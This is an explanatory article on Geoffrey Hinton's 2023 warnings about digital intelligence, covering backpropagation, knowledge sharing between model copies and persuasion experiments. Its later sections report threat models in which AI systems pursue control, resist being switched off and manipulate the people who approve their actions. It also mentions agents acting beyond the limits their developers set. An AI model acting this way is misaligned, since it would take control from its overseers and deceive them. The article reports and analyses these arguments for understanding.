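# Geoffrey Hinton's May 2023 warnings about digital intelligence

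## What did Hinton say in May 2023, and what had changed his mind?

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist and cognitive psychologist, and one of the people most responsible for the neural networks used in present-day AI. In early May 2023, aged 75 and having just left Google after ten years, he told several interviewers that he had changed his mind about AI. He now thought machines smarter than people were close, and he had begun to take existential risk seriously, meaning the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. He explained his reasoning most fully to Will Douglas Heaven, senior editor for AI at MIT Technology Review, first in an interview and then in a session at the magazine's EmTech Digital conference.

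Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. He later shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield (Mounk, *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*). He joined Google in 2013, when the company bought his small firm for $44 million (Taylor, 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*).

### Neural networks, weights and backpropagation

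A neural network is a large set of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. Hinton compares these connections with synapses, the junctions between brain cells. Engineers set the weights by training the network rather than by hand, usually with a method called backpropagation. At EmTech, Hinton explained backpropagation using a bird detector as an example. Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*, a machine transcript of the session, contains his explanation nearly word for word.

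An image of 100 by 100 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, amounts to 30,000 numbers, and the network has to turn them into one judgement, bird or no bird. In principle, a person could set the network's weights by hand to do this. A first layer of units would pick out edges, where a bright column of pixels meets a dim one. Units in a second layer would respond to combinations of edges. Two edges that meet at a sharp angle might be a beak, and a ring of edges might be an eye, or a knob on a fridge. A unit in the third layer would respond to a possible beak and a possible eye in the right positions. But there are far too many weights for anyone to set by hand, and the middle layers also have to help recognise many other objects.

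The trainer starts with random weights and puts in a picture of a bird. The network outputs about 0.5, or even odds, when the right output is 1. Backpropagation starts from that gap and works backwards through the layers, computing whether slightly more or less activity in each unit would have brought the output closer to 1, and so which way to adjust each weight. After one small adjustment to all the weights, the output is 0.501. Textbooks write the change to a single weight *w* as Δ*w* = −η ∂*E*/∂*w*, where *E* is the error, ∂*E*/∂*w* is the rate at which the error grows as *w* grows, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The trainer repeats this with many pictures of birds and other things, and the network develops useful edge and beak detectors.

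Hinton said that several groups had found backpropagation, and that what he and his colleagues did in the 1980s was show that it produced good internal representations. They showed this with a tiny language model that had 112 training examples and used six numbers to represent each symbol. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a far bigger network that also predicts the next piece of a text. Backpropagation adjusts its weights according to how far the prediction was from the actual text. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the newest of these models when Hinton spoke. He calls such systems "digital intelligence", meaning neural networks on digital computers, where exact copies of the same weights can run on any number of machines.

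### The first days of May

Heaven spoke to Hinton at a house in north London four days before the news of his departure. Press accounts call the house Hinton's home, but according to the Guardian interview that Technology Times reposted, it was his sister's and he was staying there. The New York Times also interviewed him that week. That interview took place in the dining room of his house in Toronto, according to a passage quoted in the forum thread *Geoff Hinton Quits Google*.

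The Times published its story on Monday 1 May. That day Hinton confirmed, in a CNN report carried by WHDH, that he had left Google the week before. Ten minutes after the Times announcement, a Spectator reporter arrived to interview him for *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023). Heaven's article came out on Tuesday 2 May, and Hinton spoke to the BBC the same day. The conference session followed on Wednesday 3 May. MIT Technology Review's *The Future of Intelligence* (2023) lists it as a half-hour slot at 1:30 p.m. Hinton joined by video on a borrowed or spare computer because his own had crashed minutes earlier.

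### What he had believed, and what moved him

Hinton's earlier view had two parts, one of which concerned timing. He told the Times that he had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away". In a 2021 graduation address in Mumbai, according to WHDH, he described robots taking over as "a very long way off" and said that autonomous weapons frightened him much more. He had already shortened his estimate by March 2023, when he told CBS that it was 20 years or less, down from 20 to 50 years, as Fortune (2023) reported.

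The other part concerned the brain, which Hinton believed was the better machine. He had gone into the field to understand how people learn. According to a page from MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM), he recalled at a later CBMM panel that he had thought for 50 years that making AI a bit more like the brain would make it work a bit better. In a November 2020 interview that downes.ca (2020) reproduces, he said that neural nets coped surprisingly well with small amounts of data but that "people are even better", and that the field still needed "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs".

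Hinton had expected AI to take decades to surpass the brain, mainly because he thought the models were poor imitations of it. Once he came to suspect that they were a different kind of thing, and perhaps a better one, he no longer had that reason to expect a long wait.

Hinton changed his mind for two reasons. The first was what the models could do. He told Lazarus he was "shocked" that PaLM, a Google language model, could explain why a joke was funny. He told Heaven that GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person, even though the human brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest language models had, by his estimate, between half a trillion and a trillion. Hamilton (2023) repeated the "hundreds of times" remark from Heaven's article in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*. At EmTech Hinton raised the multiple to a thousand, so it is best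 read as a figure of speech. He had also changed his mind about learning from little data. A trained model can pick up a new task from a few examples, and he thought the fair comparison was with an educated adult, who also learns quickly because of everything learned before.

Hinton's second reason was theoretical. He had been trying to work out how a brain could carry out backpropagation, the algorithm behind these models, and he told the Guardian that he "decided that maybe it can't". He had first seen backpropagation as a rough approximation of whatever the brain does. He now thought that the brain probably does something else, and that backpropagation might be the stronger method.

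The exact timing of this change is a little unclear. The Times put it in 2022, when Google and OpenAI were building systems on much larger amounts of data. Hinton said at EmTech that it had come "over the last few months". In a later conversation, Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)*, he said he became acutely aware of the existential threat at the beginning of 2023. All three accounts would fit a doubt that grew in 2022 and hardened early the next year.

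His favourite example at EmTech was a puzzle about house painting. He told GPT-4 that some rooms in his house were white, some blue and some yellow, that yellow paint fades to white within a year, and that he wanted every room to be white in two years' time. GPT-4 suggested painting the blue rooms yellow. Most people would simply paint them white, and Hinton granted that this was "not the natural solution", but it works because the yellow paint would fade in time. He was impressed because the answer depends on what fading is and on keeping track of time, and that sort of common sense had been very hard to get from older AI programs, which used hand-written logical rules. This is only one question put to one model, and a roundabout answer is weak evidence of good judgement. Hinton himself rated GPT-4's reasoning at an IQ of 80 or 90 and said that people were still better at it, but he worried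 about the direction. A friend had compared the situation to genetic engineers who have raised grizzly bears to an IQ of 65, taught them English, and now propose to raise their IQ to 210.

### The argument in four claims

Hinton made the same four claims in both the interview and the EmTech session. They build on one another, though he never set them out as a formal argument.

1. **Better learning.** Digital models store much more knowledge than a person does in far fewer connections. Backpropagation may therefore be a much better learning algorithm than the brain's.
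2. **Instant sharing.** Many copies of a model, all with the same weights, can study different data at once and pool what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights. Ten thousand copies can take in ten thousand times as much data as one. People have to teach each other slowly, in words.
3. **Control as a subgoal.** Machines did not evolve and have no built-in drives. But people will let them set subgoals, meaning intermediate aims that help towards the goal they were given, and getting more control helps with almost any goal.
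4. **Manipulation.** Systems that have read every novel and "everything Machiavelli ever wrote" will know how to manipulate people, and if they are much smarter than us we will not notice. They need no direct access to the levers of power if they can get people to pull them.

Claims 1 and 2 are his grounds for expecting digital intelligence to overtake ours. Claims 3 and 4 describe why such a system might take control and how it could do so. He concluded that it was "quite conceivable" that humanity is "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". Uncertainty was part of his argument. He said backpropagation "may be" better, and he told the Guardian that people who were confident about any of this were "crazy".

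Hinton also worried about misuse. He expected "bad actors" to use AI to sway elections and fight wars, and Hamilton quotes his remark that Vladimir Putin would not hesitate to build robots to kill Ukrainians. This danger depends on claim 1 at most, because the harmful goals are human ones. But he thought it made the problem in claim 3 worse, because a bad actor might give robots the power to create their own subgoals.

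### What he recommended

Hinton admitted that he had very little to propose. At EmTech, he said that climate change has a painful but clear remedy, which is to stop burning carbon, and that he knew of nothing comparable for AI. People need a way to make sure that machines smarter than us still do things that benefit us, which researchers call the alignment problem, and he was not sure that it has a solution. When Heaven asked about built-in guardrails, Hinton compared them to rules a two-year-old makes for his father, who will find a way to live with them and still go where he wants. He asked the people who understand the systems best to think hard about the problem. He told the Guardian that an alarm might still be worth raising without a remedy, because people saw the Year 2000 computer bug coming, made a great fuss, and fixed it in time.

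Hinton's position on stopping development is easy to misquote. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Hinton did not sign it. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* reports that he told the Times this was because he did not want to criticise Google or other companies in public before he had resigned. Two days after news of his resignation, he gave the EmTech audience a different reason. He said it might be "quite sensible to just stop" for anyone who took the existential risk seriously, but it was "completely naive" to expect that to happen, so it was "silly" to sign petitions. In Computerworld's transcript, he says that stopping "would" be rational. The machine transcript and the MIT Sloan School's report, Brown's *Why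 neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, both have "might", so he probably used the weaker word.

His first reason was competition. Google had developed the underlying technology first and held it back for several years, which it could do only while it led. When Microsoft put OpenAI's models on the market, Google had to follow. He thought countries were under the same pressure, because China would not stop if the United States did, and governments want AI for weapons. He also thought the systems were too useful to give up, above all in medicine. He thus doubted that the letter's proposal was feasible but had little disagreement with its aim. He had told the Times that companies should not scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it.

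The one hope he offered was cooperation between the United States and China. He argued that a machine takeover would be bad for everybody, so the two might agree to prevent it, as rivals have agreed over nuclear weapons. But he had also said in the Times that, unlike with nuclear weapons, nobody can tell whether a company or a country is working on AI in secret. A shared interest is of limited use if neither country can check on the other. For military AI he pointed to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997, though Hamilton adds that the treaty did not stop what were likely Syrian attacks with chlorine and sarin in 2017 and 2018.

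He has since changed his position on slowing AI. Wood (2026) reports in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* that by September 2026 Hinton had joined those asking for a slower pace.

Heaven also brought up Hinton's personal investment in Cohere, a start-up that builds large language models. *Scientists warn of AI dangers but don't agree on solutions*, an Associated Press story in Courthouse News, reports that Hinton had no plans to withdraw it because language models had many helpful uses in medicine and elsewhere. Keeping the investment is consistent with thinking that development will go on regardless, but it also meant that he stood to gain from work he thought it might be sensible to stop.

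### Google and regret

Many people first took the resignation as a criticism of Google, as the engineering institution IET noted that week, but Hinton denied this within hours. He tweeted that leaving freed him to discuss AI's dangers without weighing the effect on his employer, and added that "Google has acted very responsibly". He gave Lazarus three reasons for going: at 75 he found the technical work harder, anyone on a company's payroll censors himself a little, and he wanted to say good things about Google, which would be more credible from outside. At EmTech he said again that he did not think Google had done anything wrong. His complaint was about competition, though the misreading is understandable because he had kept quiet about all AI companies while he worked for one.

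Press accounts made Hinton sound more regretful than his own quoted words did. The Times reporter wrote that a part of him now regretted his life's work. Fortune dropped the qualifier the same day, writing that he "regrets the work he has devoted his life to". The papers quoted Hinton himself giving only the "normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he had not. When Lazarus asked him directly that Monday, he said "I don't really have regrets". He said the decision to work on AI "may have turned out to be unfortunate" but was wise at the time, because the benefits had looked great and certain and the risks distant. He repeated at EmTech that he had no real regrets, because until very recently he had thought the existential danger was a long way off. U of T News' *Humanity is at a ‘turning point’ with AI* (2023) reports that he said much the same on American television that October.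 But TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off’* quotes his remark that it might have been better never to develop AI at all.

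## Do digital models learn and share knowledge better than brains?

Hinton's case for better learning starts with a count of connections. On his EmTech figures, a trillion connections against the brain's 100 trillion and a thousand times a person's knowledge, the model's knowledge per connection relative to the brain's comes to

1,000 ÷ (1 trillion ÷ 100 trillion) = 100,000.

The looser figures in Heaven's article give a range of about 20,000 to 180,000. Hinton took this gap as evidence that backpropagation might be the better algorithm. According to Coconote's transcript, when Heaven asked what "better" meant, Hinton replied that backpropagation "can pack more information into only a few connections".

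The inputs are guesses, because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size and nobody has a way to add up what a person knows. The brain also uses many of its connections for walking, seeing and recognising faces, which no test of general knowledge would measure. Still, a ratio of 100,000 is large enough that the model could come out ahead even if the inputs were far off. The inference that a model learns better because it stores more knowledge per connection is weaker. "Learns better" could mean storing more per connection, needing fewer examples, or getting through more data in total, and brains and models do not rank the same way on all of these.

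### Knowledge per connection

For models, researchers can measure storage directly. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of GPT-style models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion weights. To find out how much a model can hold, they trained it on random strings, which contain no patterns, so that the model could predict them only by memorising them. They measured memorisation as a saving in compression:

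memorised information = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *θ*)

Here *H*(*X*) is the number of bits needed to write down the data *X*, and *H*(*X* | *θ*) is the number still needed by someone who has the trained model *θ*. As the researchers enlarged the dataset, the difference between the two grew and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. For a model with 6.86 million weights, the limit was about 25 million bits. Doubling the precision of each weight raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

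*Physics of Language Models* (2024) used synthetic facts instead of random strings and found a capacity of 2 bits per weight. It estimated that a well-trained model with 7 billion weights could store more than the contents of English Wikipedia and textbooks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight. At 3.6 bits, a model with Hinton's trillion connections could hold about 450 gigabytes.

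So models do store a lot of knowledge in few connections. It is less clear that backpropagation is the reason, as an earlier calculation by Hinton shows. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2022), he estimated that a person makes about 10 billion eye fixations in a lifetime. If each fixation is a training example and the brain has 100 trillion synapses, there are 10,000 synapses for each example. Hinton tested a similar ratio on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. He used backpropagation to train a network with about half a billion weights, and it worked well.

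That network learned by backpropagation, yet it holds very little knowledge per connection, since it uses half a billion weights to tell ten digits apart. A learner with many more connections than examples does not need to use its connections economically, whatever its algorithm.

Language models, by contrast, have far more training data than weights. Morris and colleagues give the example of Meta's Llama 3, which has 8 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

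| | Human brain, Hinton's estimate | Llama 3, 8-billion version |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 100 trillion | 8 billion |
| Training examples | 10 billion fixations | 15 trillion tokens |
| Connections per example | 10,000 | 0.0005 |

A glance carries far more raw information than a token, so the last row is only a rough guide. At 3.6 bits per weight, the model can store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits for each token it is trained on. It cannot keep the text, so it has to find patterns that help with many texts. In experiments on real text, Morris and colleagues found that once the dataset outgrew a model's capacity, the model memorised less about individual passages and began to generalise. At least part of the dense packing that impressed Hinton therefore comes from training a small network on an enormous amount of text.

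### How many examples it takes

Brains learn from far less data than language models do. According to *Baby Scale* (2026), children receive 10 to 100 million words during early development, while modern language models often train on 1 to 10 trillion, which is ten thousand to a million times as many. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) cites evidence that children handle syntax much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. Other animals also learn from few experiences. *Learning, fast and slow* (2022) reports that one bout of severe nausea is enough to put an animal off a food, and that mice learn a complicated route through a labyrinth after about ten rewards. By contrast, the figure of 2 bits per weight in *Physics of Language Models* comes from training a model on each fact 1,000 times.

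Even if GPT-4 has 1,000 times as much knowledge as a person, as Hinton suggested, it may have learned less from each word. If a well-read adult has met a billion words and GPT-4 ten trillion, the model needed 10,000 times as much text, and so learned a tenth as much per word. Both word counts are assumptions, but they show that how well the model seems to learn depends on whether we account for the amount of text it was trained on.

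The size of the gap depends on the skill. Models trained on child-sized amounts of text learn much of the grammar early. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* finds that models trained on 100 million words outperform those trained on 10 million by less than one might expect. One model trained on 10 million words scored 0.80 on BLiMP, a test of grammatical judgement. But more text often failed to help with tasks that models did badly on after 10 million words, such as forming some kinds of question. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) reports that children learn words faster as they hear more of them, while the language models tested did not, even when trained on speech addressed to children.

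One objection is that children also learn from what they see, hear and touch. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) puts the intake of the human senses at around a billion bits per second. Over the waking hours of five years, that comes to roughly 300 times as many raw bits as Llama 3's training text. Most of it is repetition, though, because one view of a kitchen is much like the next. People born blind also learn to talk and reason well without vision, the largest source of sensory data, so its volume cannot be the main explanation.

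Another possible explanation is the brain's size, because larger networks need less data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula for a language model's prediction error:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the fitted exponents are about 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β. If a model whose size and data make the best use of its computing budget were given unlimited weights, the middle term would vanish, and the data needed to reach the same error would fall by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β), or about 8.5. If the formula holds for models that large, size explains very little of a gap of ten thousand times or more.

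Hinton replied at the CBMM panel in October 2023 that there is "not nearly so much difference" between a trained language model and an MIT undergraduate on a new task. The undergraduate has a rich prior, meaning a stock of expectations from earlier experience, and Hinton saw no reason why a digital intelligence could not have one too.

There is good evidence that much of what looks like fast learning in humans depends on prior knowledge. In a 2018 experiment, Dubey and colleagues redrew a simple video game so that ladders, enemies and platforms no longer looked like what they were. Players took more than twenty minutes to finish this version, compared with under two minutes for the ordinary one.

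But the reply leaves out that the model's prior took trillions of tokens to build, while the child built hers with a tiny fraction of that. Evolution gave the child a head start, but it had to fit in a genome of about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits at most, which is less than the 8-billion-weight model can store. Using few-shot learning (picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt) as evidence for backpropagation also has a problem. Backpropagation builds the ability during training, but it does not run when the model picks up the new task. The weights stay fixed, and the model loses what it learned once the examples are no longer in the prompt.

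Models that learn from a blank slate do not seem to need much less data than they used to. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a June 2026 essay, argues that it is "not clear" that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years, and that models have improved mainly through more and better data.

### What the brain may do instead

Neuroscientists have not settled what learning algorithm the brain uses, which makes it hard to judge whether backpropagation is better. Hinton has doubted that the brain uses backpropagation since at least early 2022, when he told AIhub that it was not impossible but that he was beginning to think it unlikely.

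One of his reasons concerned how the brain processes video. A network that handles sequences can learn by backpropagation through time, which stores a stretch of past activity and then runs the error back over it. Hinton argued that a brain watching a moving scene cannot stop to go back, because it needs the same neurons for whatever comes next. When his interviewer, Stephen Hanson, suggested that a slower circuit elsewhere in the brain might do the replay and said the argument bordered on "proof by lack of imagination", Hinton agreed.

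He was surer of a more general idea. In *Geoffrey Hinton on the Exploration of Thought* (Theory and Practice, April 2022), he said that stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts weights to give better answers, had basically solved the problem of how a big network of neurons learns. Backpropagation is a very efficient way to find the direction of each adjustment, but a brain might estimate it in some other way.

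In late 2022 Hinton proposed such a route, the Forward-Forward algorithm. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) says the motive was the lack of convincing evidence that the cortex sends error derivatives backwards or stores its activity for a backward pass. Forward-Forward uses two forward passes, one with real data and one with false data. Each layer has its own score, the sum of its units' squared activity. The layer adjusts its weights to raise this score for real data and lower it for false data, so no error has to travel back through the network.

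Substitutes of this kind have generally not matched backpropagation on large tasks, which gives Hinton some support. But they are guesses at the brain's method, and they run on computers rather than on the hardware the real method evolved for. Hinton is probably right that the brain does not use textbook backpropagation, but his claim that the brain's method is worse remains a conjecture. The evidence on how many examples brains and models need to learn counts against it.

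### How copies pool what they learn

The claim about sharing is better supported, because engineers already train large models by averaging weight changes across copies. In each round, every copy computes weight changes from its own data, and then all the copies apply the average, so they start the next round identical.

Take three copies of a network with just two weights, which start at 0.50 and −0.20.

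| | Change to weight 1 | Change to weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy A, reading medical notes | +0.06 | −0.03 |
| Copy B, reading case law | 0.00 | +0.06 |
| Copy C, reading computer code | +0.03 | 0.00 |
| Average | +0.03 | +0.01 |

All three copies now have the weights 0.53 and −0.19. Copy B's first weight has changed, though training on the case law alone would have left it the same, so B has learned a little from medical notes it never read. The slope of an average error is the average of the slopes, so *n* copies that average after every step learn exactly what one copy would have learned from all their data together, in about 1/*n* of the time if communication takes no time.

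Hinton told the BBC, in a passage that Fortune (2023) quotes, that it was as if there were 10,000 people and "whenever one person learned something, everybody automatically knew it". The comparison overstates what a single step does. Copy A's data called for a change of 0.06, but the copy got only half of that, so a fact that appears in only one copy's data may need many repetitions before the copies learn it. Hinton also said that this sharing was how chatbots could know so much more than any one person. If so, the thousandfold knowledge in his first claim comes largely from the amount of data that the copies can process, and is weaker evidence that each copy learns well.

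People cannot share knowledge by copying weights because no two brains have the same wiring, and a synapse's effect depends on the neurons it joins and everything they connect to. Hinton told Heaven that he could not copy his weights into Heaven's brain because "your brain isn't exactly the same as mine". A teacher can only provide words and examples, and the student has to adjust a different set of connections until they give similar answers.

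That channel is narrow. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* puts the information rate of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. At that rate, a person would need about 50,000 years to pass on one full set of changes to a trillion weights, at 16 bits each. Engineers can compress such an update because much of it is redundant, but the difference in bandwidth is still very large.

Hinton illustrated the benefit of shared learning by comparing a doctor who has seen 100 million patients with one who has seen a thousand. For a disease that affects one person in 100,000, the first has seen about a thousand cases and the second has most likely seen none. The first doctor can also easily spot trends that don't show up in a thousand patients. Digital models have this advantage wherever records exist and someone is allowed to train on them. Because they can make up for learning slowly from each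 example by training on many more, the brain's ability to learn from fewer examples does little to weaken Hinton's overall warning.

A member of the EmTech audience asked whether the models would level off once they ran out of text. Hinton called that possibility "a ray of hope" but thought there was plenty left to learn from images and video.

### Mortal and immortal computation

Two machines can use the same weights only if they carry out the same instructions with the same results, which takes careful manufacture and a lot of energy. In the Forward-Forward paper, Hinton considered giving up the ability to copy weights exactly and using cheap analogue hardware instead. Each chip could compute with its own electrical quirks. A learning method like Forward-Forward could train the chip to use those quirks without needing an exact description of them.

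The weights would then be useless on any other chip. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes Hinton calling such a computation mortal because "it dies with the hardware". Ordinary software is immortal in this sense because its knowledge survives the machine.

Hinton changed his mind while doing the same work. He told the CBMM panel that he had been thinking that spring about analogue computation and how to save energy, when he "suddenly realized" that digital intelligences, with their many identical copies, might be better than what people have. Keeping the copies identical had seemed wasteful, but it also let them share knowledge. He added that digital minds probably used too much energy to have evolved, and needed people to build them.

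At EmTech, Hinton joked bleakly, "We've got immortality, but it's not for us." He meant that if a computer fails, someone can load the model's stored weights onto another computer that runs the same instructions and bring the model "to life again".

Some researchers draw the opposite conclusion from the same distinction. *Mortal Computation* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence may require systems whose software is inseparable from their hardware, and that such systems have advantages relevant to problems such as climate change. However, the most capable models so far have all been immortal, meaning their software can be separated from their hardware.

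### What happens after training

The main limit on Hinton's account is that the averaging happens during training. Once a company releases a model, its weights normally stay fixed. Thousands of copies may be talking to users at once, but if one learns a useful fact from a chemist, the others do not. The fact stays in the text of that conversation or in notes the system saves for later. The company may train the next version on users' conversations, which would spread the fact, but only after weeks or months.

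Continual learning, in which a model keeps updating its weights while in use, would remove this limit. In 2026 it remained unsolved for the leading language models. New training tends to damage old knowledge because both rely on the same weights. Sharing updates among copies would add another problem, because a lie or a private detail that a user gave one copy could spread to all of them.

Frequent averaging needs very fast links, which is one reason to keep the machines close together, but distance is less of an obstacle if copies train separately for a while between averages. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets each group of machines take hundreds of training steps alone before it averages with the rest. In their tests with eight groups, it performed as well as ordinary training with about 500 times less communication.

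## Why would smarter machines seek control, and could they manipulate people?

A machine that learns faster than people, and shares what it learns with its copies, might still do only what people ask of it. Hinton's reason for doubting this is an argument about goals, which took him a few sentences at EmTech. Laid out in steps, it goes like this:

1. Machines did not evolve, so they have no built-in drives. Their goals come from people.
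2. People will let machines set their own subgoals, because that makes the machines more useful.
3. More control helps with almost any goal.
4. A machine capable enough to notice this will therefore tend to seek more control, whatever goal people gave it.

### Control as a subgoal

People come with motives such as finding food and staying alive. Hinton's remark about evolution mostly clarifies that he did not expect machines to want power as an ambitious person does. Brown reports that Hinton's "big worry" was that someone would "wire into them the ability to create their own subgoals".

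Most subgoals are harmless. Someone who wants to fly to Europe must first get to an airport, and an assistant that cannot work this out needs a person to list every step. AI Business mentions two early attempts to solve this problem, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, which linked chatbots with other programs to carry out simple tasks in sequence. Companies have since built agents that plan and carry out long jobs, so Hinton was right that people would let machines set their own subgoals.

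*Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023) quotes Hinton calling control "a very general subgoal that helps with almost all goals". Money, computing power, permission to act without asking and staying switched on all help, whether the goal is to cure a disease or rob a bank. By August 2025 Hinton was listing survival separately, predicting that smart AI agents will quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control (Fortune, 2025).

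The idea predates Hinton's interest in it. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that goal-seeking systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and resist changes to their goals. Even a chess robot would resist being switched off, because it could not win games while off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) as "instrumental convergence", meaning that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. He also argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so an intelligent machine would not necessarily be kind.

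Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of the claim in 2021, which a toy example illustrates. Suppose a machine can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it reach any of three others. If its goal is equally likely to rank each of the four outcomes first, staying on is the better choice for three quarters of possible goals. With 99 outcomes open to a machine that stays on, the share is 99 in 100. But this reasoning assumes a machine that chooses perfectly and a goal drawn at random. Engineers do not draw goals at random, so we cannot infer from the result how often a trained system would behave this way.

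Hinton added little to the logic of the argument, but he applied it to language models that millions of people already used, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom were writing about hypothetical machines. He also explained why people would willingly take the dangerous step, and how a machine could use manipulation to get the control it sought.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that smarter machines would "tend to" seek control. A system that translates a letter would gain too little from more control to justify seeking it. The argument is strongest when a goal is open-ended, takes a long time to pursue, and is one that people might interfere with.

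Hinton has more recently suggested that an AI could take control even if it understood what people wanted. In an interview reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), he imagined an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent one might decide to get rid of people, but a "really smart" one would see that people wanted less carbon dioxide so they could have a better world to live in. He thought that even a benevolent AI much smarter than us would often take control away "because that's the way to get stuff done". He also cited that year's reports of AI agents acting outside the limits their developers had set.

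He has also qualified what he said about evolution. Fortune (2026) reports that he compared the race among companies to build the smartest AI to the competition among bands of chimps that shaped human nature. He expects that race to produce "things that aren't nice beings towards us". If he is right, commercial selection may give machines something like built-in drives. They also learn from human writing, in which many people seek power. Neither point weakens his conclusion, which requires only that a machine have a goal and be able to plan.

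### Weapons that choose their own subgoals

In Hinton's bad-actor scenario, a ruler has good reason to give robots an objective and let them set their own subgoals. Nguyen reports in *'Godfather of AI' warns that 'bad actors like Putin or DeSantis'* that Hinton, speaking of robots built to kill Ukrainians, said anyone who wants them to do the job well will not want to "micromanage" them. A robot soldier that has to wait for instructions at each step is slow, and an enemy can jam its radio.

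The ruler then has the same problem as everyone else. If the robot's goal is to win a battle, an order to withdraw could stop it from winning. However, armies strongly want weapons that obey a recall, and a general would not knowingly deploy one that ignored it. The scenario is most convincing when a government skips the testing because it is losing a war or fears that its rival will deploy first.

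### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, rejected the argument in the same MIT Technology Review article. In the passage AI Business quotes, he said he completely disagreed that machines would dominate humans "simply because they are smarter". Among humans, he said, "the most dominating are definitely not the smartest", and there were plenty of examples in politics and business.

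According to The Decoder, LeCun later attributed the wish to dominate to a drive found in species with hierarchical social structures, and said it has "absolutely nothing to do with intelligence". Chimpanzees and wolves have this drive, but orangutans, which are clever and mostly solitary, do not. LeCun agrees that machines will surpass people in every domain, but he expects them to be like a politician's staff who are brighter than their boss and don't want the job.

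This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that intelligence brings ambition with it, but Hinton's premise is that control is useful, even to an agent that has no appetite for it. A charity director may dislike fundraising and office politics and still want a bigger budget, because it would feed more people. LeCun's examples from public life also don't fit Hinton's case well. Hinton is thinking of a gap in intelligence more like the one between an adult and a toddler. The gap between a president and a clever adviser is small, and laws and rival advisers hold the adviser in check.

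LeCun's answer to the argument about usefulness is that engineers will build machines that do not seek control. "We'll design them not to," he said in a Wired interview that AIPressRoom reposted. He may be right, but his answer assumes a solution to the alignment problem. Hinton told Rothman that nobody knows how to stop machines from ever wanting control.

Hinton's answer also does not prove that a trained system will pursue control, even if control would be useful to it, or that it will do so strongly enough to override its training to defer to people. How trained systems behave is an empirical question, and the two men disagree mostly about how well training will work.

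### The manipulation claim

Hinton thought a smart machine would still be dangerous if it could only answer questions while people kept control of the bank accounts, the weapons and the off switch. He argued that a model that had read Machiavelli and was much smarter than us could manipulate those people into acting on its behalf, and "you won't realize what's going on". Brown reports his example that a skilled manipulator could "invade a building in Washington" while staying somewhere else, an evident reference to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

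At EmTech, Hinton compared such manipulation to a parent asking a two-year-old whether he wants peas or cauliflower. The child thinks he is making a choice and does not realise that he could refuse both. The parent has only set the options, without lying or changing the child's mind about vegetables.

Simple guardrails are vulnerable to manipulation because most of them rely on a person to make the final decision. An engineer reads the machine's report and approves the next step, or a committee decides whether to switch the machine off. If the machine wrote the report and drew up the options, the person's approval gives little protection. More human checks help only if the machine cannot manipulate those people too.

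### Experiments on persuasion

Researchers cannot test a machine far smarter than people, but they have measured how well current models change minds. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, Nature Human Behaviour, 2025) describes 600 short online debates involving 900 people, on topics such as school uniforms. Each person debated either another human or GPT-4. Some opponents received the person's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics.

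When GPT-4 had these personal details, the odds that a person would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than in a debate between humans (95% confidence interval, 26% to 161%). Setting ties aside, those odds mean GPT-4 was the more persuasive debater 64.4% of the time. Without the details, the odds were 21.9% higher, a difference that could have been due to chance.

*Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error in the original paper, and the difference between GPT-4 with the personal details and GPT-4 without them was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.07). Many readers had taken the original result as proof that personal data makes AI persuasive, and the original paper had encouraged that reading. The advantage over human debaters stands.

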